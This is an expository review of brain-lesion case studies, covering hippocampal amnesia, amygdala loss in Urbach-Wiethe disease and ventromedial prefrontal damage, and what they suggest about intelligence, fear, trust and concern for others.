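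K.C. lost nearly all of both hippocampi in a motorcycle accident in 1981. *Memory as Social Glue* describes him as polite and friendly, with intact general intellectual ability. But he rarely starts a conversation, though he was an outgoing thrill-seeker before the accident. His other brain injuries could explain the change, since they were extensive and included damage to the amygdala and thalamus. Damage outside the hippocampus can also make cases of developmental amnesia harder to interpret. *Social cognition in a case of amnesia with neurodevelopmental mechanisms* reports that scans of a patient called M.L. suggested some tissue loss in both amygdalae.

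Amnesic patients can also cooperate well with people they know. Duff and colleagues had four patients play a game in which they described abstract shapes for a spouse or friend to arrange. The patients made up labels, such as "siesta man" for a shape like a person leaning against a tree. Over repeated rounds, their descriptions became shorter as quickly as healthy people's did, and they still used the labels months later. When the partners made up the labels, the patients learned little. They apparently learned labels well when they could build on what they already knew, but not when they had to memorize someone else's.

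Memory of past events may also supply material for imagining future ones. K.C. cannot imagine events in his own life, past or future, although he does well on tests of reasoning and planning. But H.C. can construct future scenarios, as *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* shows. She may use her remaining hippocampal tissue, or piece together a plausible future from general knowledge, much as Jon inferred that he had taken the elevator.

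### Intelligence without new memories

Gradual learning survives hippocampal damage best, including motor skills, familiar routes, routines and facts that come up repeatedly. Even H.M. learned some things this way, so his case doesn't show what would happen to someone who could form no new lasting memories of any kind.

An adult in that condition might still do well on an IQ test, as D.C. did, because most of the problems take only a few minutes and draw on knowledge learned long ago. They could not learn a new job, or work on a problem for a week without written notes, and would soon forget being corrected. Because general intelligence includes the ability to learn, they would have only part of it, however high their score. A child who could never form lasting memories would be much worse off, unable to acquire the language and knowledge that D.C. could still use to reason.

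## Amygdala damage: fear, trust and care for others

People who lose the amygdala on both sides of the brain usually keep their intelligence and most of their emotions, but they may react differently to danger and to strangers. H.M.'s operation removed too much other tissue to show what the amygdala does. Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare inherited disorder, provides better evidence because it can destroy both amygdalae and leave most of the surrounding brain intact.

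### The amygdala's parts and the disease that damages them

The amygdala is a cluster of small nuclei. The two groups most relevant here are the basolateral amygdala, which resembles cortex in structure, and the central-medial amygdala, which resembles the striatum. Experiments on rodents suggest that the basolateral part lets an animal choose actions for their expected results, while the central-medial part supports habits (van Honk, Terburg and colleagues, *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*, 2022). For example, a rat that presses a lever for food will stop once it loses its appetite for the food, unless the pressing has become a habit. The central-medial part also drives fast defensive reactions, such as freezing, and the basolateral part normally inhibits it.

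Urbach-Wiethe disease is named after the two Austrian researchers who described it in 1929. It comes from mutations in *ECM1*, a gene for a protein in connective tissue. A person normally has to inherit a faulty copy from each parent. Patients tend to have papery, inflamed skin and hoarse voices, and in many of them calcium also builds up in the inner temporal lobes, mostly in and around the amygdala. There are fewer than 150 known cases worldwide, according to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's *How does our brain regulate generosity?*.

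Urbach-Wiethe disease damages the brain gradually, and to different degrees in different people. In *How can key findings from patients with Urbach-Wiethe Disease (UWD)*, Staniloiu and Markowitsch (2023) describe a 19-year-old man who has the mutation but no significant calcification so far. A diagnosis alone therefore does not show that someone's amygdala is damaged. Severe cases can also involve epilepsy or paranoia.

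These complications make some results hard to interpret. Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues tested two patients whose amygdalae had degenerated completely in *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion* (2010). The framing effect is the tendency to choose differently when the same outcome is described as a gain or as a loss. Brain scans had linked it to the amygdala, but both patients showed it as strongly as other people did. They were also more willing to gamble. Talmi and colleagues concluded that either the amygdala does not cause the effect, or the disease is not a pure case of amygdala loss.

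### S.M., the woman without fear

The best-known patient is S.M., an American woman whose amygdalae have almost entirely calcified. She scores in the normal range on tests of IQ, memory, language and perception. In the 1990s, researchers found that she could not recognize fear in photographs of faces. The problem was specific to emotion, since people with such damage can still recognize whose face they are seeing, as Adolphs, Tranel and colleagues (1995) note in *Fear and the Human Amygdala*. According to *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice*, she could draw happy, sad, angry and disgusted faces but not a frightened one.

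Her trouble with faces may come from looking less at the eyes, as people with amygdala damage tend to do. Wide eyes are one of the clearest signs of fear. In the Martinos Center's *It's All in the Eyes*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that the amygdala helps people attend to the whites of another person's widened eyes but is not necessary for perceiving or feeling fear.

In *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear*, Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues (2011) describe their attempts to frighten S.M. when she was 44. She had told them for years that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them. But when they took her to an exotic pet store, she held a snake for more than three minutes, stroking its scales and touching its tongue. She asked 15 times whether she could touch one of the larger, more dangerous snakes, and the researchers had to stop her from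 touching a tarantula. She never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. When they asked why she wanted to touch animals she knew were dangerous, she said she was curious.

At Halloween, the researchers took S.M. to a haunted house in an old sanatorium with five women she had never met. She led the group through the dark corridors, calling to the others to follow. When actors dressed as monsters jumped out, the other women screamed, but S.M. smiled, laughed or tried to talk to the monsters. She frightened one of them by poking it in the head. She reported no fear, though she was as excited as she would be on a rollercoaster.

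Ten frightening film clips produced little or no fear in her either, but films chosen to make her happy, sad, angry or disgusted did so. She said that most people would find the frightening clips scary, so she evidently understands what fear is and when others feel it. People have held her up at knifepoint and at gunpoint, and she was once nearly killed in an act of domestic violence. She remembers being upset and angry at these times, but not afraid.

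Few single-patient studies are as convincing as this one, because the tests were so varied and S.M. had no trouble feeling other emotions. She has a normal IQ and knows that certain animals and situations are dangerous, but she has great difficulty noticing a threat and learning to stay away from it, a problem that an IQ test would not detect. Feinstein and colleagues think this difficulty has contributed to the number of crimes against her.

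### Her guilt and generosity

For three months, S.M. carried a small computer that prompted her three times a day to rate 50 emotion words. She consistently gave the lowest possible rating to only six of them. These were four words for fear and nervousness, along with "guilty" and "ashamed."

Guilt often comes from concern about having hurt someone, so its absence could mean that S.M. cares less about other people. But healthy people may also seldom feel guilty at a randomly chosen moment, and the researchers collected no diaries from healthy people to compare with hers. The police reports they obtained describe her as a victim, and she has never been convicted of a crime.

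Nautilus' *How Your Brain Decides What Matters* (2026) reports that S.M. also told researchers she once gave her only coat and scarf to a homeless man she met in the middle of winter. If her account of this one occasion is accurate, a person with almost no amygdala can still make a sacrifice to help someone else.

Her lack of fear may have made the gift easier, because many people would not have approached the man. Patients with damage to both amygdalae rate strangers as more approachable and trustworthy than healthy people do, so some of their friendliness may come from a lack of wariness rather than extra warmth. Still, the story, if true, is a reason to doubt that fearlessness alone makes people callous, even though *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* finds many of the same fear deficits in people with psychopathy.

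### Panic without an amygdala

In their 2011 paper, Feinstein and colleagues proposed that S.M. had lost the link between her cortex, which could still recognize a snake, and the intact circuits in her hypothalamus and brainstem that organize a fear reaction. They predicted that a threat arising inside her body, such as the pain of a heart attack, might still frighten her because it could reach the brainstem without passing through the amygdala.

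They tested the idea in 2013 with S.M. and identical twins with Urbach-Wiethe disease, A.M. and B.G. All three inhaled air containing 35 percent carbon dioxide, which causes a feeling of suffocation, and all three felt fear and had panic attacks. Nature's *Researchers scare 'fearless' patients* (2013) reported that the result contradicted a long-standing assumption that people need the amygdala to feel fear.

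In a later experiment, the twins received infusions of isoproterenol, a drug that acts like adrenaline. Both became anxious, and B.G. had another panic attack. A.M., who did not panic, said she had not noticed any breathlessness. Both twins also seemed less aware of their heartbeats than usual. This gives some support to Hebben and colleagues' suggestion that H.M. rarely mentioned hunger or pain because he had lost his amygdalae. The amygdala may help people notice some sensations from inside the body, even though they can panic without it.

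A little amygdala tissue survives in these patients. In B.G., for example, the disease has destroyed the entire basolateral amygdala but spared parts of the central nucleus, according to *Acceleration of inferred neural responses to oddball targets* (Abivardi, Korn and colleagues, 2023). It is simpler to suppose that the panic came from elsewhere, probably the brainstem, than from this remaining tissue. To have caused S.M.'s panic, the tissue would have to respond to carbon dioxide but not to anything frightening that she sees or hears.

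The result also fits Byrnes's division of the brain. He puts the amygdala in the Learning Subsystem, where it would learn which sights and sounds should set off reactions that the brainstem and hypothalamus produce. S.M.'s behavior in the pet store fits less well. If the human brainstem contains an innate alarm for snakes and spiders, it should have gone off even without an amygdala. Perhaps people have to learn to fear snakes, or perhaps the alarm exists but works through the amygdala. The second possibility would be a small problem for Byrnes's account.

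B.G. has average intelligence, and her memory, attention and mental flexibility are normal. Like S.M., she is very poor at recognizing frightened faces, though she can hear fear in a voice. She has fewer social contacts than most people, and one study found subtle changes in her motivation to help others. If caring about other people depended on the amygdalae, the change would presumably be large, because she has lost nearly all of both.

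### A group with more fear, not less

The largest known cluster of people with Urbach-Wiethe disease lives in Namaqualand, a region in northwestern South Africa. Historians of the disease trace the cluster to a brother and sister from Cologne who settled in the Dutch colony in the mid-1600s. Helena Thornton, a psychologist at the University of Cape Town, and her colleagues located 34 patients. The Dutch neuroscientists Jack van Honk and David Terburg began to study them in the 2000s and expected to find people like S.M.

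The patients seemed calm and good-natured but showed heightened fear responses in tests, and many suffered from anxiety. Terburg says it took five years to get these findings published. Scans from a powerful new MRI scanner near Cape Town partly explained them, showing that the calcium deposits were concentrated in the basolateral amygdala and that the central-medial part was intact. If the basolateral part normally restrains the central-medial part, losing only the basolateral part should strengthen defensive reactions, while losing the whole amygdala, as S.M. has, should remove them.

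Five people with this pattern of damage have taken part in most of the later experiments. One of them, Maria, is 47, has a job, runs a household and is raising two teenage sons. The researchers had excluded people with problems such as alcoholism, and none of the five in the 2022 study had a psychiatric disorder. Their IQs matched those of the comparison group. Both groups scored at the low end of normal by Western standards, but van Honk and colleagues warn against using those standards because schools in the region are poor and the vocabulary test did not translate well into Afrikaans.

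The missing tissue also affects how other parts of the brain work. *The Basolateral Amygdalae and Frontotemporal Network Functions for Threat Perception* reports scans of five such patients and 12 other people as they looked at threatening faces and bodies. The patients had less activity than the others in the temporal pole, at the front of the temporal lobe, and more in several parts of the medial prefrontal cortex. Some of their unusual behavior may therefore come from healthy regions working without their usual input.

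### Trusting strangers with money

In a trust game, a player receives some money and decides how much to send to a partner. The experimenter typically multiplies that amount, and the partner then chooses how much to return. A player who sends a lot profits if the partner is fair but loses money otherwise, so most people send only part of what they have.

In *Generous economic investments after basolateral amygdala damage* (2013), van Honk, Eisenegger and colleagues found that people with basolateral damage playing an investment game invested about twice as much in unfamiliar partners as healthy people did. Their behavior is hard to describe as trust because they didn't expect a fair return. They may have wanted to give the money away, or they may not have considered the likely return.

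In another experiment, five people with basolateral damage repeatedly played an investment game with two partners, one trustworthy and one not. Healthy players soon invested more in the trustworthy partner, but the patients never adjusted their investments. In a similar task that involved no other people, the patients learned from good outcomes but not from bad ones. This weakness could explain why they kept sending money to a partner who cheated them, even if the damage had not changed how much they cared about other people.

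### Refusing to sacrifice one person

In the 2022 study, the five patients and 11 healthy people from the same area considered 50 dilemmas. Some raised no moral question. In others, the choice was whether to harm one person to benefit several, and in 15 of these the harm was death. In the trolley dilemma, for instance, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone flips a switch that sends it toward one person instead.

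| Type of dilemma | Difference in "yes" answers between patients and comparison group |
|---|---|
| No moral question | +3 percentage points |
| All moral dilemmas | −27 percentage points |
| Moral dilemmas in which the victim would not die | −8 percentage points |
| Moral dilemmas in which the victim would die | −61 percentage points |

The differences in the first and third rows are small enough to be due to chance. In the last row, the two groups did not overlap at all. All 11 healthy people but none of the five patients said they would flip the switch in the trolley dilemma. Ten of the 11 healthy people but none of the patients were willing to sacrifice one person in testing a vaccine that would save millions. It made no difference whether they would have to push someone or only flip a switch, or whether their own life was among those at stake.

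The patients understood the problems. When the researchers interviewed them about the trolley dilemma, all five knew what would happen if they did nothing. Four said they found the sacrifice too distressing, and the researchers quote the phrase "hurts too much." The fifth could only say that her choice felt like the best thing to do. The patients did accept one trade-off. More than half of each group would promote a vaccine that protects many people but makes a few ill. In that case, the victims are anonymous and nobody has to harm them directly.

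Van Honk and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing two ways of valuing a choice. A "model-free" system attaches a value directly to an action, such as killing, based on past rewards and punishments. A "model-based" system predicts what an action will lead to and values the result. They propose that the model-based system depends on the basolateral amygdala, which would explain why their patients reject killing however many lives it would save. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tend to make the opposite choice.

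But the hippocampus may matter just as much. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* that people with damage to both hippocampi are also more likely than others to refuse to sacrifice one person. Skin measurements showed that they had greater emotional arousal during the task. The hippocampus and basolateral amygdala often work together, so damage to either could disturb the same process.

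Whatever the mechanism, indifference explains these answers poorly, because someone who did not care about other people would have no reason to find an imaginary killing painful. The patients seem less influenced by the fate of the people on the other track, whom they could save only by causing a death themselves.

### Sharing and working for others

The trust game and the dilemmas make people with basolateral damage look unusually kind, but a sharing experiment gave a different impression. *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage* (Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues, 2025) compared five patients with 16 healthy people of similar background. Each participant listed eight people and placed them on a scale of social distance, from 1 for the person she felt closest to, to 100 for a random stranger. She then decided how much of a sum of money to share with each. The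 recipients had no say, so she had nothing to gain by being generous.

Everyone gave less to people they felt less close to, but the patients' generosity fell more steeply, and they gave less overall. Luca Lüpken, one of the researchers, says that they were as generous as the healthy participants toward people close to them and clearly more selfish toward the rest. Differences in empathy, personality or the size of their social networks did not explain the result. The claim that generosity toward friends survives applies to only four of the five patients. In Scientific American's *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity*, Tobias Kalenscher, who led the study, writes that the fifth was ungenerous to everybody, even her closest friend.

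Kalenscher and van Honk began another experiment in November 2025, in which participants squeezed a handheld device to earn money for another person, rather than dividing money between themselves and others. A harder squeeze earned more. People without amygdala damage squeeze much harder for someone they love than for a stranger. Nautilus reports that the women with Urbach-Wiethe disease squeezed just as hard for strangers as for loved ones.

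### Does the basolateral amygdala calibrate concern?

Kalenscher and van Honk argue that this region calibrates concern for others rather than creating it. On their view, it helps a person weigh their own interests against someone else's, taking into account who the other person is and what the situation calls for. Without it, people fall back on simple rules. Kalenscher suggests these rules might be to assume that others are trustworthy, never to harm anyone, and to keep the money unless the recipient is very close to them. The patients may have learned some of these rules in childhood and not revised them since.

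This would explain why patients with the same kind of damage were too generous in one task and not generous enough in another. If the damaged region simply produced concern for others, losing it should have made the patients less generous in every task. They still had some concern, since they shared money with their friends and worked for strangers.

But the proposal allows a different rule for each task, and the researchers chose the rules after seeing the results. The rule for the trust game also doesn't fit well, because people who assume that others are trustworthy should expect a fair return, and these patients did not.

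The effort test is harder to reconcile with the 2025 conclusion by Kalenscher and colleagues that the region resolves conflicts between selfish and altruistic motives. The test was meant to remove most of that conflict, so if they were right, the patients should have behaved normally. Instead, the patients did not distinguish between friends and strangers at all, whereas in the sharing experiment they did so more sharply than healthy people. Kalenscher and colleagues could reply that squeezing is tiring, so a conflict remains, or that the patients' real problem is adjusting to social distance. If the second reply is right, it is unclear why the patients adjusted too much when sharing money.

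Elizabeth Phelps, a Harvard psychologist who studies emotion and decision-making, thinks van Honk is doing a good job of linking his work with patients to animal research. She finds the idea of a social compass intriguing but is not yet entirely convinced. She says the amygdala helps people detect what they care about so that they can make decisions, a role that need not be specifically social.

The patients also have trouble outside social situations, which is a reason to share her doubts. They failed to learn from losses in a task that involved no other people. Van Honk also told Nautilus about unpublished tests of their sense of smell. The women detect odors normally and recognize fish and coffee, but they have trouble identifying other smells and do not realize it. In rodents, the basolateral amygdala helps the animal learn what a smell means, such as danger or food. A general problem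 with learning and updating what things are worth could affect how the patients respond to smells, money and people.

The group is also so small that researchers keep testing much the same few people, so these experiments do not independently confirm one another. The comparison groups came from similar communities but had not grown up with the hoarse voices and visible skin changes that can set people with the disease apart from their neighbors. That experience might make someone less generous to acquaintances, regardless of any damage to the amygdala.

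The experiments are also hard to connect with everyday life. When Kalenscher visited Maria in January, she was looking after two orphaned children who did not seem to be related to her. He thinks her condition may result in a kind of extreme altruism that others could exploit. His impression fits the effort test, but one would not have predicted it from the sharing experiment.

There is therefore good evidence that some concern for others survives basolateral damage, but the idea that this region calibrates that concern is still a hypothesis. These patients still have a working central-medial amygdala, so their cases don't show that people can care about others with almost no amygdala. The evidence for that is much weaker and comes mainly from S.M. and B.G.

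Animal experiments suggest that amygdala damage could also reduce care for others. Given a choice between a treat for itself alone and a treat for both itself and another rat, a healthy rat often prefers that both eat. Kalenscher's team found that rats with damage to the basolateral amygdala had no such preference, even though they got the same treat either way. The rats and the women may differ because of their species, or the women may have formed their attachments before the disease had destroyed much of the amygdala.

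### Early and late damage

Researchers can choose how much tissue to remove from a healthy monkey and at what age. David Amaral of the University of California, Davis, studies rhesus monkeys, which normally watch a stranger for some time before they approach. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *In Search of the Social Brain*, he found that monkeys whose amygdala was removed in adulthood begin interacting with a stranger at once and approach a mock snake just as quickly. Amaral concludes that the amygdala acts as a brake, giving an animal time to evaluate a possible threat.

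These monkeys were evidently still interested in company, since they sought it sooner than usual. S.M. was similarly eager to touch snakes and talk to monsters. In both cases, losing the amygdala seems to have removed a reason to stay away without affecting the reasons to approach.

Earlier damage can have a different effect. Bastiaansen, Thioux and Keysers (2009), in *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions*, cite research in which monkeys that lost the amygdala at two weeks old were more fearful than normal around other monkeys. So monkeys can develop a fear of others without an amygdala, perhaps especially if they have never been able to learn which animals are safe.

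Age at the time of damage may also matter in people. S.M.'s damage began very early in life, while patients who lose the amygdala later can often still recognize a frightened face. One explanation is that a child needs the amygdala to learn what fear looks like, but an adult can use that knowledge without it. Olson and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for the cerebellum's role in social skills.

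A middle-aged man known as F.F. provides some evidence about guilt after damage in adulthood. *The Role of Amygdala in Self-Conscious Emotions* (Piretti, Pappaianni and colleagues, 2020) reports that a rare disease had damaged both of his amygdalae and some surrounding tissue. He solved 34 of 36 visual reasoning puzzles but did poorly on two other tests of abstraction. The researchers showed him photographs of people and asked him to imagine them criticizing him. Some criticisms were about social standards, such as having put on weight, and others were about serious harm, such as having destroyed someone's life.

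F.F. felt less shame than 13 healthy men when he fell short of a social standard. But his shame at harming someone was normal, and so was his guilt. He also had trouble telling ordinary social behavior from a breach of the rules, so he may have felt less shame because he did not see what he had done wrong. His guilt suggests that an adult can lose much of the amygdala and still mind having hurt other people. However, scans taken when he was diagnosed also showed damage to the hypothalamus and other structures, and much of the abnormality in his amygdalae had faded by the time of the tests.

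### Losing one amygdala

Daniel Böttger, who has worked as a neuroscientist, published an account in 2026 of what happened after surgeons removed a brain tumor about the size of his fist. They also took out his right amygdala, the edge of his right hippocampus and a large piece of his right temporal cortex. He writes that he has felt fear only once in the two years since, for an instant, as he fell off stilts. His depression ended, and his IQ seems to have risen by seven points, though he is waiting for a second test.

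Some of his friends liked him less afterward because, they complained, he could no longer read their faces well and did not comfort them when they were worried. Böttger says that commiserating with people used to be automatic and now takes deliberate effort, which he routinely makes for his children but not for every adult. This sounds a little like the sharing experiment, in which patients remained generous mainly to those closest to them.

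Not all of this should be attributed to the amygdala. Böttger still has the left one, and he has had radiotherapy, chemotherapy and several further operations. Before the surgery, he had epilepsy, depression and test anxiety, any of which could have lowered his first IQ score. Relief at having survived and years of meditation may have contributed to his cheerfulness. He recommends that doctors consider removing the amygdala to treat some psychiatric disorders, but losing it does not reliably protect people from misery. A.M. has lost both of hers, and severe depression that was not responding to treatment kept her out of an experiment that her twin joined.

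## Ventromedial prefrontal damage and psychopathy: intelligence with less concern for others

People who lose the amygdala on both sides usually still care about at least some other people. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, can weaken concern for others more, and it often leaves IQ intact. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reports that the region has no clearly defined borders. Tumors, burst blood vessels, strokes and head injuries cause most of the damage, so two patients rarely lose exactly the same tissue.

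### E.V.R.

E.V.R. was the comptroller of a home-building firm, a married father of two and a leader in his community. When he was 35, surgeons removed a tumor from beneath his frontal lobes, and the operation damaged the ventromedial region on both sides. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio, who described the case in 1985, found that his scores were normal or superior on nearly every standard test of intelligence, language, attention and planning.

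Even so, he lost jobs because he was disorganized and unreliable. He ignored his family's warnings and put all his savings into a partnership with a man his old firm had fired, and went bankrupt. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* adds that he went through two divorces in two years and could spend two hours or more choosing a restaurant. The original report, quoted by Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023) in *Economic and social values in the brain*, says he would compare menus and seating plans and drive to each place to see how busy it was.

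Eslinger and Damasio called the change "acquired sociopathy," but the comparison is loose. Many of E.V.R.'s decisions harmed E.V.R. himself. He also found a new partner soon after his first marriage ended, so he still wanted company. He had lost tact and the judgment to tell which people deserved his trust.

A more recent patient, M.J., has a similar profile. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* reports that he scored 95 for verbal ability and 117 for perceptual reasoning. The examiners found him disinhibited, self-centered and lacking in empathy. He also did poorly on some memory tests, so his problems were not purely social.

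Such changes don't follow every injury to the region. In *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy*, De Oliveira-Souza, Paranhos and colleagues (2019) found 85 cases in the literature of lasting antisocial change after brain damage, which they consider surprisingly few. They also cite patients who showed no such change despite extensive damage to both frontal lobes. They count one patient, K.M., among the 85, with an injury at age 16, but also cite the report of his operation, in which a surgeon removed a large part of both frontal lobes, as an example of damage without sociopathy. Both classifications could be right if his behavior was worse while the injured tissue was still in place.

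### Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio wanted to explain how someone who knew so much could make such bad choices. He proposed that feelings in the body normally guide our choices. When an action turns out badly, the body reacts, perhaps with a racing heart or a sinking stomach, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and that reaction. When a similar choice comes up, the link revives the feeling and steers the person away, often before they have finished reasoning. Damasio called these stored reactions somatic markers, from the Greek word for body. *Unconscious knowledge* explains that the brain can also reproduce the feeling without the bodily change, through what Damasio calls the "as-if body loop." On this view, E.V.R. could have listed everything that was wrong with his business partner and still felt no unease about him.

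Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues tested the idea with a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task. Players draw from four decks, two of which pay large sums but carry even larger losses. The other two pay less but leave the player ahead in the long run. Healthy players gradually moved to the better decks and began to sweat slightly just before reaching for a bad one. Patients with ventromedial damage kept choosing the bad decks and didn't sweat beforehand.

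This result fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it. The missing sweat could result from poor learning, since someone who hasn't learned that a deck is bad has no reason to dread it. Messimeris and colleagues add that the game mixes several demands, which makes a low score hard to interpret. For example, the bad decks can look better at first, so players have to abandon an early preference. Patients with ventromedial damage have trouble doing that in simpler games too. Damage to the outer side of the frontal lobes can also lower scores, though Schneider and Koenigs cite a study of 344 people in which poor gambling was most strongly associated with ventromedial damage.

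These patients still feel emotions. In one gambling experiment, they enjoyed winning money as much as other people did, and their bodies reacted normally. Their skin responds less than usual to disturbing pictures, but they reported normal emotions when experimenters put them into different moods. Bechara and Damasio suggest that the region matters for emotions about what might happen, such as the prospect of losing money, but not for emotions about what has just happened.

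A competing theory holds that the region puts the value of different things on a common scale, so that a person can compare a meal with a sum of money. Damage should then make preferences inconsistent. Patients sometimes prefer A to B and B to C but C to A, although the effect is small and they still choose readily. They also keep choosing a food after eating their fill of it. Their bodies presumably register that they are full, but this doesn't lower the value they put on the food. E.V.R.'s trouble with restaurants fits this theory at least as well as Damasio's, because he knew plenty about the restaurants but had no settled sense of which was better.

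### Working for a stranger

If the region helps people decide what things are worth, damage to it might also change how much they value another person's welfare. Patients with ventromedial damage give away less money in economic games than other people do, but this could reflect either indifference to others or a stronger desire to keep money. Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* by asking people to exert effort instead of giving up money.

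The researchers tested 25 patients with ventromedial damage, 15 patients with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. The groups were similar in age, in apathy and on a test of attention and mental flexibility. Each participant first squeezed a handle as hard as possible so that the researchers could adjust the task to the participant's strength. On each of 150 turns, the participant could rest and earn one credit, or squeeze at 30 to 70 percent of their maximum and earn between two and ten. Half the turns earned money for the participant and half for a stranger. The participant had seen only the stranger's gloved hand, waving from the other side of a door, and believed that the stranger would never know about the task. The stranger was working with the researchers, but no participant reported suspecting this.

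The patients with ventromedial damage earned about as much for themselves as the other groups did, but for the stranger they earned about 27 percent less than healthy people and 24 percent less than patients with damage elsewhere. They chose to work for the stranger less often, and when they did, they squeezed hard enough on only 87 percent of attempts, compared with 95 percent when working for themselves. Healthy people managed 97 or 98 percent for both. Weakness does not explain the difference, because the patients could reach the required force when working for themselves.

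The researchers also used a mathematical model to estimate how much effort reduced the value of a reward. Models of this kind usually take the form:

value of an offer = reward − K × effort²

K measures how strongly effort puts a person off, and squaring the effort makes hard work count disproportionately more. Suppose a participant can earn eight credits by squeezing at 50 percent of their maximum, which was level 4 on the study's scale, so the squared effort is 16. Resting is worth one credit, so the participant should work only if the offer is worth more than that. The values of K below are invented, but the last is 2.2 times the second, about the ratio the study found.

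| Who is choosing, and for whom | K | Value of the offer | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind of patient, for themselves | 0.20 | 8 − 3.2 = 4.8 | Work |
| Patient with damage elsewhere, for the stranger | 0.25 | 8 − 4.0 = 4.0 | Work |
| Patient with ventromedial damage, for the stranger | 0.55 | 8 − 8.8 = −0.8 | Rest |

Nobody picks the better option every time, so the model includes a second number for how consistently a person chooses. The groups did not differ reliably on it, which is evidence that the patients weren't just choosing more carelessly when the money was for someone else. All three groups had a higher K for the stranger than for themselves, so healthy people were also selfish, though less so.

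Compared with other patients with ventromedial damage, those with damage close to the midline were less willing to work for the stranger and more willing to work for themselves, while those with damage further to the side showed the opposite pattern. Because the comparison was only among patients, it doesn't show that losing the lateral tissue makes anyone more generous than a healthy person. The finding also comes from just 25 people, whose injuries often covered several parts of the region.

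This experiment is the best evidence that the region contributes to concern for others. The group was large for such rare damage, and the patients' normal effort on their own behalf rules out a general loss of motivation. Their injuries were small, averaging about three cubic centimeters, less than a teaspoonful. The patients still helped some of the time, so the damage had weakened their motivation to help but not abolished it. The experiment tested only their willingness to help a stranger, so they might work as hard as anyone else for a friend or a daughter.

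### Empathy without help

A smaller experiment found no loss of motivation. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, showed 40 photographs of child refugees to 13 patients with ventromedial damage. Before each photograph, the patients chose whether to describe the child's appearance or write about the child's feelings. They chose feelings 47 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for patients with damage elsewhere and 37 percent for healthy people. The groups also made similar choices in a second task, where they could consider their own reaction to a picture or another person's. Scheffer and colleagues had expected the patients to avoid empathy.

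The researchers tested so few patients that they could have missed a modest difference. The two experiments also measured different things, since writing about a child's feelings takes little effort and doesn't help the child, while squeezing the handle is tiring and earns the stranger money. A patient might be willing to think about suffering but not feel moved to relieve it. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that patients may lack the bodily reactions that turn empathy into help. They also describe an earlier experiment in which participants overheard someone talking about a personal tragedy and then divided money with a partner. Other participants gave more to a partner they believed was suffering, but patients with ventromedial damage did not.

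Some of these patients' trouble comes from a lack of social skill. They often misread facial expressions, especially fear and disgust, and they can't respond to distress they don't notice. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* describes tests in which patients had to match the emotions of cartoon characters or complete a comic strip about a social situation.

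But the handle task involved no faces, and the screen displayed how much the stranger would gain. Patients can also learn what other people want. In *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence*, Su, Garvert and colleagues (2025) had 33 people with medial prefrontal damage predict whether someone else would prefer a small sum now or a larger one later. With feedback, their predictions were correct about 80 percent of the time. Patients with damage elsewhere did about as well, and healthy people did slightly better. Poor social skill therefore can't fully explain why patients did less for the stranger.

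### Damage in infancy

E.V.R. had 35 years to learn how to treat people before his operation, and adults with this kind of damage can usually still say what they ought to do. In 1999, researchers at the University of Iowa, including Damasio, described two young adults who had been injured before they were 16 months old.

One of them was a woman who had been run over by a vehicle when she was 15 months old. She seemed to recover within days, but at three she hardly responded to punishment. Her teachers thought she was intelligent. She stole, lied and abused other people, and by 14 she needed to live in a treatment facility. After she had a baby at 18, she was dangerously insensitive to its needs. The other was a man who had surgery at three months old to remove a tumor from his right frontal lobe. He finished high school, but afterwards he ran up large debts, committed petty thefts and sometimes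 assaulted people. He also had a child and did not look after it. Neither of them showed remorse. Both came from stable homes, and their siblings behaved normally.

Both patients scored in the normal range on tests of general knowledge, arithmetic and verbal reasoning. They played the gambling task much as patients injured in adulthood do, but their moral knowledge was worse. When they discussed moral dilemmas, they thought mainly about how to avoid punishment, as ten-year-olds typically do. They also came up with few ways to resolve conflicts. The Iowa team had studied more than 25 patients injured as adults. Those patients could solve such problems in the laboratory and generally did not steal or attack anyone.

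The adult cases suggest that people need this region to act fully on their concern for others, because E.V.R. still knew the rules and the patients in the handle task knew what the stranger would gain. The two early cases suggest that people also need it to learn that concern. A child learns that hitting is wrong partly because a scolding or a playmate's tears feel bad. If the region links situations to feelings, a child with damage there might hear the scolding without learning much from it. Byrnes's account would allow for both effects, since the damage could cut innate social drives off from learned knowledge.

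However, these were only two people, and the woman had damage on both sides while the man had it only on the right. De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues list more than a dozen others whose damage dates from birth or early childhood, but they selected people who had behaved antisocially, so the list can't show how often early damage leads to such behavior.

Like the Iowa man, one man in Kliemann and colleagues' study of hemispherectomy had surgery at three months, but he lost his whole right hemisphere. Yet he reasoned normally about emotions and rated his own empathy unusually high. Perhaps the Iowa man's damaged right hemisphere interfered with his healthy left one, or his problems had some other cause.

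The Iowa researchers also compared their two patients with children who lose the left hemisphere early and still learn to speak fairly well. The patients had compensated much less, despite devoted parents and years of treatment. In the woman's case, the most obvious substitute, the same region in the other hemisphere, was also damaged.

### Sacrificing one person to save several

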